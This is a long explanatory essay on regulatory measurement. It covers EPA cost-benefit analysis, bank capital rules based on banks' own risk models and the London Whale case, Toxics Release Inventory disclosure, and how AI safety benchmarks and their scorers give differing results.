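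Trump defended the change by arguing that voters elect the President but not the commissioners. That is a serious argument, and some supporters of cost-benefit analysis had long wanted independent agencies included in White House review. But the same order also gave the White House power over the agencies' budgets and legal interpretations, which has little to do with better analysis.

The method is poorly suited to some of the rules now under review. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quoted by Speck (2026), Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center argue that rules on taxes and benefit payments should be exempt because the required analysis gives little useful guidance. Such rules mostly move money from one person to another, and a standard analysis counts a dollar moved as neither a gain nor a loss.

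### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

In January 2026 the EPA weakened some pollution limits and tightened others for new gas turbines, which power companies and data centres use to generate electricity. In its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the agency said it would stop estimating the dollar value of the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It would still report emissions in tons, and would resume the dollar estimates once it was confident enough in the modelling.

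The EPA explained that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. It objected especially to a shortcut that assigns each ton of pollution a national average value. A ton released near a large city harms many more people than a ton released in a desert, and the effect also depends on weather and chemistry. The agency also questioned whether to count benefits in places that already meet the national air standards.

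These uncertainties are real, but the EPA put a dollar value on the rule's savings even though they were uncertain too. It estimated that the turbine rule would save companies between $34 million and $87 million at a 3% discount rate. Most of that came from fuel savings at a new class of efficient turbine. The agency admitted that it did not know how many of these companies would build, and assumed two to four every five years. On the same assumption, its yearly figures for nitrogen oxides, which help form both ozone and fine particles, add up to somewhere between a fall of about 765 tons and a rise of about 220 tons by 2032. Because the EPA put no dollar value on those tons, readers cannot tell whether the rule is worthwhile. At $10 million a life, between four and nine additional deaths would outweigh the savings.

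The omission may not matter much for this rule, since pollution could fall. The EPA's 2024 analysis estimated the health benefits of an earlier proposal at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. But an internal email extended the new approach to every proposal from the EPA's air office, including the repeal of greenhouse gas limits for power plants, according to *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (The New York Times, 2026).

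An EPA spokesperson objected to that kind of headline, saying in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering". The objection has some basis, since the turbine analysis describes asthma attacks and early deaths in words, and the 1993 order allows agencies to weigh effects they cannot price. But the order also tells agencies to quantify benefits as far as feasible, and the EPA had been doing so for decades.

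*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick 2026) answers the agency point by point. Bryan Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating these benefits, so he is defending his own work, but outside scientific panels had repeatedly endorsed the approach. The panels also found that fine particles cause early deaths and that the evidence supports counting harm at low concentrations, with no safe level. The software already reports ranges as well as single estimates, and Hubbell and Krupnick add that the EPA did not try to quantify the uncertainty in its cost estimates.

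The stakes are much larger for other rules. When the EPA tightened the national standard for fine particles in 2024, it predicted up to 4,500 fewer early deaths and $46 billion in net benefits in 2032. At $10 million a life, preventing 4,500 deaths is worth $45 billion. Prevented deaths like these have made up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation for decades, so leaving them unpriced removes the best economic argument for many rules.

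By October 2026 the EPA was proposing to relax limits on some oil and gas wells. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) summarises the gain in economic surplus in millions of dollars and the increase in pollution in a separate table of emissions.

### Changing the method with the policy

The numbers matter even if each government chooses a policy and then a method to suit it. The first Trump administration had already left the benefits of reducing particles out of its case for revising a rule on mercury from power plants, and the Biden administration restored such benefits. If the numbers had no influence, nobody would need to change them. Many statutes do not make the analysis decisive, so the EPA could have published its usual estimates and relaxed the limits anyway, but its opponents could then have quoted the agency's own count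 of deaths.

The 2023 change was also easier to defend than the 2026 one. Lowering the discount rate made benefits look larger, but the new rate applied to every rule, and the budget office first published a draft, took public comments and consulted peer reviewers. The EPA announced its 2026 change in the analysis of a finished rule and promised peer review only for whatever method comes next. It also stopped putting a dollar value on benefits it had previously priced, while still counting costs in dollars. Someone who thinks a 2% discount rate is too low can redo the calculation at 3%, but can't do the same for a benefit the agency has left out.

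Outsiders can try to fill the gap because the EPA's software is public. The agency said that repealing greenhouse gas standards for cars would save Americans money. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, an August 2026 paper by Joshua Linn and Kristen McCormack, estimated that the repeal would cost them more than $700 billion over about 25 years. It was published by Resources for the Future, the research institute where Hubbell and Krupnick now work. In November, Hubbell and two colleagues there estimated that the car and power-plant repeals would lose about $780 billion in air-quality benefits, in addition to the lost climate benefits.

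Economists gained much of their influence over regulation through Reagan's order, and another order could take it away. Graham and Revesz, who ran OIRA for presidents of different parties, both wanted agencies to count costs and benefits, but they still argue over how. In a reply to Revesz's account of his time in office, Graham and Noe (2026) discuss what kind of fairness analysis should accompany the total costs and benefits. When Hubbell was an EPA official, he estimated the deaths that an air rule would prevent, and OIRA had to consider his figures. Now that he publishes such estimates from outside the government, the agency is free to ignore them.

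## Bank capital rules that relied on the banks' own models

OIRA's economists review calculations that other officials have made. In the 1990s, bank regulators instead let the largest banks calculate their own risk, much as AI developers now test their own models. The results helped determine how much capital each bank had to hold.

Capital is the funding a bank does not have to repay, mainly shareholders' money and profits it has kept. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital can lose $8 billion before it owes more than it owns. Managers generally want less capital, because the same profit then gives shareholders a higher return. But if the bank fails, its deposit insurer and sometimes taxpayers bear part of the loss.

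### Value at risk

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed in 1988 that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. That accord dealt with the risk that borrowers fail to repay. In 1993 the Committee proposed a standard formula for the capital banks should hold against losses from changes in the prices of their bonds, shares or currencies. Banks asked to use the models they had already built, and the Committee agreed, on terms set out in its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996).

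The models had to calculate value at risk, a loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $10 million at 99% confidence expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. A common method is to take the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days, calculate how each day's changes would affect the bank's present holdings, and rank the results. The fifth-largest loss is roughly the value at risk at 99% confidence.

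This figure does not measure the bank's loss on the hundredth day, which might be $12 million or $500 million. A trader who sells insurance against very rare events can collect premiums for years while barely affecting the value at risk.

The Committee fixed the confidence level at 99%, required at least a year of price data, and based the charge on price moves over ten trading days. A bank then had to hold the higher of the previous day's value at risk and three times the average over the last 60 trading days. Banks could estimate a ten-day figure by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16. For a bank with a steady one-day figure of $10 million, the requirement is

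$10 million × 3.16 × 3 ≈ $95 million.

If a different model gives $5 million for the same holdings, the capital requirement falls to $47 million. If business loans require 8% capital, the freed capital would support about $590 million in extra loans, although the bank's trading is as risky as before.

Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high, and some said their models were precise enough to need no multiplier. The Basel Committee kept it, replying that markets produce extreme moves more often than the usual statistics assume, that the past is an imperfect guide, and that models based only on end-of-day holdings miss what happens during the day. Later that year the Basel Committee (1996) reported estimates from several major banks' actual holdings, which indicated that the banks' models would generally require less capital than the standard formula. It considered this appropriate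 because the models gave credit for spreading risk and the lower requirement encouraged banks to build good models, though it also encouraged them to build models that produced low estimates of risk.

### Counting the bad days

To discourage low estimates, the Basel Committee required banks to compare each day's value at risk with the next day's trading result, which is called backtesting. A day when the loss exceeds the model's figure is an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate 99% model should produce two or three exceptions. The Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of “Backtesting”* (1996) sorts the results into three zones and raises the multiplier as exceptions accumulate. The last two columns below apply its multipliers to the two models in the example.

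| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital if the model gives $10 million | Capital if it gives $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | $95 million | $47 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $108 million | $54 million |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $111 million | $55 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $115 million | $58 million |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $119 million | $59 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $122 million | $61 million |
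| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $126 million | $63 million |

The zones balance the risk of flagging an accurate model against the risk of missing an inaccurate one. An accurate model has five or more exceptions, enough to leave the green zone, 10.8% of the time by chance. A model that covers only 98% of days, instead of the required 99%, has four or fewer 43.9% of the time and so stays in the green zone. The Committee knew that no single cut-off would avoid both errors, but thought a clear though imperfect rule "preferable to a purely judgmental standard".

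In the yellow zone, the multiplier rises unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas OSHA bore it when it wanted to limit benzene. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, such as a market upheaval.

The penalty is small compared with what a bank can gain by understating its risk. Suppose that the correct figure is $10 million and that daily results follow a normal distribution. A model that gives $5 million would then have about 30 exceptions a year, far into the red zone, yet even at the highest multiplier the bank would hold $63 million in capital instead of the $95 million it should. Only the supervisor's power to reject the model makes such a large understatement unprofitable. Smaller understatements are harder to catch, since a model that gives $9 million would stay in the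 green zone about half the time.

### From trading to lending

Under the 1988 accord, nearly every business loan required the same amount of capital, €80,000 for each €1 million lent. This gave banks an incentive to lend to riskier companies, which they could charge more interest without holding extra capital. The next accord, Basel II, tried to remove this incentive by letting banks estimate each borrower's probability of default in the coming year. Germany introduced it in 2007.

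The regulators' formula turns the bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default into a capital requirement. Under the formula's standard assumptions for a medium-term loan to a large company, a bank that puts the probability at 1% needs about €74,000 of capital for a €1 million loan. If it puts the probability at 0.5%, it needs about €56,000. Under a more advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

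Default-risk models take much longer to backtest than trading models, which can be tested every day. A company with an estimated 0.5% annual chance of default should default only once in 200 years on average, so checking the estimate takes several years of records on many borrowers. Supervisors had to approve the default-risk models in advance, but many banks had more than 100 of them with thousands of parameters, and German supervisors did not have enough staff to examine them all at once.

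### The German loan records

That shortage of staff helped create a good natural experiment. German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, a bank would therefore use its own estimates to calculate the capital required for some loans but not others, and it reported default probabilities for both. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used this overlap to study the 45 German banks that adopted the models, out of 1,603 in their sample.

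They first compared the estimates with actual defaults between 2008 and 2012. For loans under the new system, the banks' estimated default rate averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. For loans where the estimates did not affect capital requirements, the same banks' estimates were accurate in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the modelled loans, an increase of 76%.

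The financial crisis is unlikely to explain the gap, because the gap persisted through the recovery and the crisis would not have made banks misjudge only one group of loans. The two groups could still have contained different kinds of borrower, so the researchers looked at companies that had borrowed from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new system. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year. The estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower, enough to reduce the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

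The interest rates suggest that the banks did not simply make mistakes. They charged an average of 8.8% on the loans they rated as safer and 7.9% on the others, so the people setting prices apparently knew something that the capital models left out. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower default probabilities for the same company.

The error was largest for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, because a model that had predicted defaults reasonably well did worse once capital requirements depended on it. The bias was also stronger under the advanced version of the new system, where banks supplied more of the inputs. The researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud, and default estimates for existing customers did not suddenly drop when their loans moved to the new system.

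The reform also shifted lending toward large banks, the only ones that could afford the models. They increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept the standard approach. A small savings bank competing with them for the same borrower now had to hold more capital than they did against an identical loan.

The Basel Committee could also compare banks' models directly, because its 1996 rules required banks to be able to run their models on a test portfolio. In 2013 it published the results of exercises in which banks assessed the same hypothetical holdings. For one diversified trading portfolio, the highest capital figure was more than twice the lowest, partly because national supervisors used different multipliers. For loans, the differences could move a bank's capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a benchmark of 10%, although most banks were closer. Supervisors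 can use such exercises to decide which banks to question first, but not to identify the correct answer.

### The London Whale

In early 2012 a London office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, was trading credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies default. Its positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. In January the office went over its limit for value at risk, and at the end of the month the bank switched to a new model. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the new model roughly halved the reported risk, which put the office back under its limit even though it had not sold anything.

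Demos, a think tank critical of the large banks, points out that a careful bank runs a new model beside the old one for several months before relying on it. JPMorgan did not, and the traders then took more risk. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. In May it went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter as $129 million instead of $67 million.

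JPMorgan's own inquiry found that part of the calculation ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This error probably halved the estimate of how much prices moved. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) rejects the idea that the bug was innocent and argues that the bank knew the new model would let the office take bigger risks. Both accounts could be true, because people look hard for errors in a model whose results they dislike, and can easily miss an error that brings them back under a limit.

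### What bank examiners can do

The bank had regulators on its premises throughout. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, keeps resident examiners at the largest ones all year. The examiners read reports to managers and directors, question traders and risk staff, and check samples of loans and models. They also grade the bank on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market prices. When they find a weakness, they can tell the board to correct it and check whether it has. The public seldom learns of these findings, because examination reports are confidential.

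Anthropic has compared some of its outside evaluators to resident examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority. They may examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination commits a crime. The OCC can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, make it hold more capital, fine it, and remove its executives or ban them from the industry. Another agency can end its deposit insurance. A bank can contest a formal order before an administrative judge and then in court, though most banks prefer to settle with their examiners long before that.

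None of this stopped the Whale trades. Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013) reports that the bank sent the OCC documents showing hundreds of breaches of its risk limits. OCC officials told the Senate hearing that they had focused on parts of the bank they considered riskier, and one agreed that the new risk measure should have been a red flag. The model made the office look safer, and may therefore have made it look less worth examining. The legal powers were more useful afterwards, when JPMorgan agreed in September 2013 to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators, including $300 million to the OCC.

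### Better information or simpler rules?

Even so, a bank knows more about its borrowers than a regulator in Basel or Washington can, and a rule that ignores this knowledge has drawbacks. The flat weights of 1988 required as much capital for a risky business loan as for a safe one. The German study also contains evidence in favour of the models. The models that supervisors had approved were better at distinguishing companies that would default from companies that would not, even though their estimates were too low overall. The large banks also increased their lending most to companies with low estimated risk, as the reform intended, but the estimates for these companies were the furthest below actual defaults.

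Standard formulas depend on someone's judgment too. Travis Hill, chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, doubts that regulators can measure losses from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures with a complex standard formula, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued in a 2012 speech that the capital rules had become too complicated to work. A model with thousands of parameters and a few years of data fits the past closely but predicts badly, and hardly anyone outside the bank can check it. He preferred to rely more on the leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets without adjusting for their risk. Among about 100 large banks at the end of 2006, this simpler ratio was better than the risk-weighted one at distinguishing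 those that later failed from those that survived.

A bank with $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of capital has a leverage ratio of 4%, however its models weight the assets. Its risk-weighted ratio is 10% if the models weight the assets at $40 billion, and 13.3% if they weight them at $30 billion. An outsider could calculate the leverage ratio from the published accounts, which lets journalists and small shareholders take part in the argument. But a bank that had to meet only the leverage ratio could replace government bonds with speculative loans and need no more capital, the same problem that led regulators to let banks use models. Behn and colleagues see their results as support for simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, but acknowledge that they did not weigh the harm against the benefits of extra lending.

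### The 72.5% floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee kept the models but limited how far they could lower a bank's capital requirement. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard formulas. If the standard figure is $100 billion and the models give $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion, and at 8% its capital requirement rises from $4.8 billion to $5.8 billion. Once a bank reaches the floor, a model that produces a lower figure does not reduce the requirement further. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, an article on the Committee's monitoring, reports that the floor would have raised requirements for 6% of banks at the end of 2021 and would do so for almost a quarter by 2028.

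The Committee planned for countries to start applying the floor in January 2022 but postponed the date by a year because of the pandemic, according to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*. Several large jurisdictions took longer. Most of the new framework has applied in the European Union since 2025. The United Kingdom published its final rules in January 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, two years later than it first planned. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) explains that British banks can keep their existing trading models for another year, in case the rules need to match those of the United States. The British floor rises in stages until 1 January 2030, according to KPMG's *Basel 3.1*.

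In March 2026, American regulators instead proposed that the largest banks calculate their capital only once. At present these banks calculate it twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. Michelle Bowman (2026), in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy*, a speech she gave as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, calls this duplication a burden without matching benefits. According to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*, the proposal would stop banks from using their own models for loans or for operational losses such as fraud. They could still use them for trading, where the regulators rejected the output floor.

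The proposal would also replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, as Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) describes. This addresses the problem of the trader who sells insurance against rare events, because a possible $500 million loss would raise the average. Supervisors can compare a trading model with real results every day, while the German banks' loan estimates stayed too low for five years. This is a reason to keep the models in trading, even though that business produced the London Whale, and remove them from lending.

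The Federal Reserve (2026) expected the whole package, which also changes a surcharge on the largest banks, to reduce capital modestly. Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

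## Published numbers: pollution disclosure and AI safety benchmarks

A bank shows its risk models to its supervisors, and the public sees only a few of the results. By contrast, in 1986 Congress required factories to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they released each year. It set no new limits, so any pressure to release less had to come from people who read the figures. Companies and academics now publish safety scores for AI models, partly in the hope that buyers, journalists and officials will use them to put similar pressure on developers.

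### What plants had to report

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 4,000 people. According to *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, Americans learned a month later that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from a similar plant in West Virginia. In 1985 another leak there sent dozens of people to the hospital. The next year Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act.

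The provision creating the Toxics Release Inventory was a last-minute addition to the Act. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, explain that neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest in it, because publishing information seemed weak compared with legal limits and penalties. As a shortcut, the sponsors chose the chemicals by combining two lists that officials in New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up for their own states.

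The law applied to manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees. A plant had to report on a listed chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The plant reported on a standard form how many pounds it released to air, water, land and underground wells, and the EPA put the figures in a public database. To keep costs down, Congress let plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and let them choose the method.

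Congress and the EPA chose the measure, and each plant calculated its own figures. Nobody set a level at which a plant had to act. The law mainly changed authority by letting anyone with access to the database challenge a plant using the plant's own figures.

### How people used the figures

In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year. He later recalled that companies "denounced the figure as environmental paranoia". When the plants filed their first reports, the total for air was 2.7 billion pounds, nearly 34 times his estimate. Companies could not easily dismiss this total because they had supplied the data themselves. According to Graham and Miller, it strengthened the case for the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which brought new controls on toxic air pollution.

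Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied how journalists and investors reacted when the EPA released the first data in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and the share prices of companies in the inventory fell relative to the rest of the market. The average company lost $4.1 million in market value that day. The fall is good evidence that the figures gave investors new information about pollution, which they apparently expected to cost the companies money, perhaps through lawsuits, clean-ups or stricter rules. However, a lower share price doesn't by itself reduce a plant's releases.

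At first, residents depended on reporters and campaigners to interpret the data. In April 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that cost about $450,000 to build. A user could type in a zip code, see which local plants released which chemicals, read what scientists knew about their toxicity, and send a prewritten fax to the company's president. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned his members that they would have to make further cuts. Graham and Miller call the people who build such tools "navigators" and regard them as a new source of political power.

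The same disclosure could matter more in one town than in another. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012), a study of 25,523 plants, found that a plant's emissions got more press coverage when more newspapers were nearby. The economist Nicholas Sanders found that new inventory data changed households' beliefs about nearby pollution, although earlier researchers had found no effect on their behavior.

Officials used the inventory too. GAO found that states used it to charge fees and plan for emergencies, and that the Internal Revenue Service used it to find companies that owed tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. Publication gave the public more influence partly because agencies with legal powers used the same figures.

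### Real reductions and paper reductions

Reported releases fell 46% between 1988 and 1999, with most of the fall in the first five years. By 2011, releases of the original core chemicals had fallen by over 60%, according to Kraft (2014). The EPA (2024) reported that releases were 21% lower in 2022 than in 2013. People often credit disclosure for the early fall, but *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui's study of petroleum refineries, treats this as a hypothesis to test.

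There are good reasons to test whether disclosure reduced pollution. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the national fall in releases to surface water. One had closed, one was running below capacity because of weak demand, and one had installed equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA. Between 1995 and 1997, plants that had released over 100,000 pounds cut their total by 7%, while smaller polluters increased theirs by 4%. Pressure on the largest polluters would produce this pattern, but so would chance, because plants selected for an unusually bad year tend to release less afterwards.

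Some of the reductions happened only on paper. A plant might report a process as on-site recycling one year, then reclassify it the next as "in-process recovery", which it didn't have to report. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) presents a telephone survey of plants about the reasons for their reported changes. Graham and Miller cite a finding that such paper changes accounted for half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994. Changes in reporting could also increase the figures. When paper mills adopted new estimating methods for 1994, some of their reported methanol emissions rose tenfold.

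The reporting thresholds also made pollution appear to fall more than it did. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 3,800. Its releases have fallen by 5%, but the database shows a fall of 100% because the plant now uses too little solvent to have to report. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this kind of non-reporting could explain up to 40% of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts. She also found that ignoring the thresholds when dividing plants into four groups, from cleanest to dirtiest, could put up to 45% of them in the wrong group.

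Even accurate figures measured only the pounds released, not how dangerous the chemicals were. A plant that stopped releasing 50,000 pounds of a mild irritant would drop down the list of top polluters, while one that released 500 pounds of a potent carcinogen would hardly appear on it. Graham and Miller found that executives who responded to the inventory wanted above all to be off the next list. That favoured quick fixes such as substituting one chemical for another, and an unlisted substitute could be just as toxic.

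Who had to report mattered as much as the choice of unit. Metal mines first had to report for 1998, and in 1999, 108 of them released 4.0 billion pounds, compared with 2.3 billion for about 20,700 manufacturing plants. For its first decade, the inventory left out most of the country's largest polluters.

In December 2006, under pressure from the White House budget office to reduce paperwork, the EPA let more plants file a short form that left out quantities. For most chemicals, it raised the limit on releases for using the form from 500 pounds to 2,000. The EPA said this would affect less than 1% of the pounds reported nationally. GAO counted reports instead, and found that more than 22,000 of the nearly 79,000 detailed ones could disappear and that about 3,500 plants could stop giving any figures. By the EPA's estimate, which GAO thought too high, industry would save about $6 million a year,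 or roughly $270 for each report lost. Both counts were correct, but only GAO's showed that residents might lose the figures for a nearby plant. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

### Five safety benchmarks taken apart

Most public safety benchmarks for chatbots consist of a set of prompts, such as requests for help with fraud, and a scorer that judges whether each answer was unsafe. The scorer is usually another AI model with written instructions. Readers normally see only the resulting percentage.

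In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (November 2026), Khan and Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology separated the prompts of five well-known benchmarks from their scorers. They scored the answers to each benchmark's prompts with all five scorers, giving 25 combinations. They tested 13 models that anyone can download, including three altered so that they seldom refuse. Each model answered each prompt once, and every scorer judged the same answers, so any disagreement between scorers came from the scoring.

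The scorers sometimes disagreed widely. The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe, because it counts nearly any reply that isn't a refusal as unsafe. The scorer from JailbreakBench, which looks for specific harmful details, rated 12% of the same answers unsafe. The other three scorers rated 29%, 35% and 45% of them unsafe.

For the typical model, the unsafe rate varied by a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and 9.9 when the prompts changed. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive. They did not test whether the judge model, its instructions or the cut-off mattered most.

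Rankings varied most in the middle. One of Google's Gemma models was always among the three safest, and two of the altered models were always among the four least safe. But a model adapted for finance ranged across nine of the 13 places depending on the combination, and one adapted for medicine ranged across six. A hospital choosing between two respectable medical models would probably be choosing from this middle group.

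The benchmarks also agreed much more closely on some harms than others. The average correlation between two benchmarks, where 1 means they ranked the models in the same order, was about 0.84 for fraud and 0.85 for adult content, but 0.39 for hate and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. People disagree about where explanation ends and assistance begins, for instance when someone asks how a surveillance camera could reveal private information, and each benchmark's scorer uses its own dividing line. All five benchmarks took their categories from AI companies' usage policies, so the companies influenced what counted as harm.

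### How a scorer can reorder two models

This gives discretion to whoever chooses the scoring protocol. In an invented example, two models each receive 100 harmful requests. Model A refuses 70, answers 28 with a vague general explanation, and gives usable instructions for 2. Model B refuses 90 and gives usable instructions for 10.

| Scorer | Model A unsafe | Model B unsafe | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
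| Counts any answer | 30% | 10% | B |
| Counts only usable instructions | 2% | 10% | A |

Neither scorer has made a mistake. A school might reasonably want a chatbot that refuses to discuss such things at all, while a police force worried about bombs would care about the usable instructions. A third scorer could count a usable answer as 1 and a vague one as some fraction w. Model A then scores 2 + 28w and Model B scores 10, so the models tie when

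w = (10 − 2) / 28 ≈ 0.29.

Anyone who thinks a vague answer is more than 29% as bad as a usable one should prefer Model B. Model A's maker can advertise its result from the strict scorer and Model B's maker its result from the broad one, so both can truthfully claim to lead on safety.

If a law requires developers to evaluate their models but does not specify what counts as valid evidence, developers still decide that themselves. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore want them to publish the full scoring protocol, explain why they chose it, and report whether the result survives other reasonable choices. Critics could then weigh the data behind a safety score differently, as critics of the Toxics Release Inventory could with the pounds of chemicals that plants reported releasing. Scorecard and the EPA both combined the plants' figures with toxicity data, which they could do because the figures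 were available for each chemical at each plant.

### What safety scores leave out

The score in the example treats all usable instructions as equally harmful. Most real benchmarks do the same, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks. It found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished degrees of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. In addition, 81% tested only for known risks with fixed prompts, and 68% used single questions instead of conversations. The exact counts depend on manual coding, so Yu, Engelmann and colleagues advise reading them as trends.

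A pass rate also doesn't reflect how many people use the model. A plant that doubles its output and changes nothing else reports twice the pounds to the Toxics Release Inventory, but a chatbot company's score stays the same when its users double. Yu and colleagues illustrated this with a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health crises. In conversations about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as large, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on rough assumptions about usage, and they do not present it as a count of teenagers harmed.

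People who build safety benchmarks also have doubts about them. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (November 2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five of these people, four of whom worked in industry. The interviewees hoped benchmarks would measure progress, allow comparisons between companies and hold developers to account, but they often did not know whether anyone was using the ones they had published. For safety decisions about real products, the industry participants described internal methods, such as deliberately attacking the model and studying user logs. One thought that companies publicised safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign.

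Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The others had no plans to, because they lacked time, money or any sign that updating mattered. With only five participants, recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts, the study is better evidence of how a benchmark can fall out of use than of how often this happens. If the pattern is common, a company may be publishing one set of numbers and basing its decisions on another. A pollution report could also differ from what a plant's engineers knew. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*, industry's estimates have sometimes dramatically understated releases. But the plant had a legal duty to file a report every year.

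### Do evals borrow the authority of standards?

The weak agreement on privacy and hate raises the question of who should write such tests. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), two information scientists at the University of Michigan, argue in their essay *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the language of standards has helped the wrong people gain the authority to write them.

Abdu and Jacobs use "standard" as it is used in medical devices or food safety, to mean an agreed way of carrying out a technical process. Experts in the subject develop the standard, and a recognised body usually approves it. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has rules for voting, balancing the interests represented, and handling objections. A company can then test its product against the standard. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the order is reversed. A company or research group releases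 an eval without any such process, and people then treat a good score as though the model had met a standard.

One argument is that evals shift authority over AI in three steps. First, officials and companies describe evals in terms that suggest they are neutral, expert and widely agreed on. Governments then accept evals as a way of governing AI, in place of rules that a legislature or agency would have to defend. Finally, whoever writes the evals comes to seem an expert on what they measure, so a company that tests for election misinformation or harm to children gains credibility on elections and children. On this account, authority moves from regulation to evals, and from specialists in consumer protection, civil rights or privacy to specialists in AI.

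As evidence, Abdu and Jacobs cite OpenAI's description of itself as "leading the way in safety" on subjects including child safety and bias. They also cite the US government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evals central to its work. In Senate testimony they quote, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, said the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and asked for money to develop it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation and putting technical expertise in charge. But in the quoted passage Amodei asks for funding, not for delay, and the evidence from the five benchmarks suggests he was right about the state of the science.

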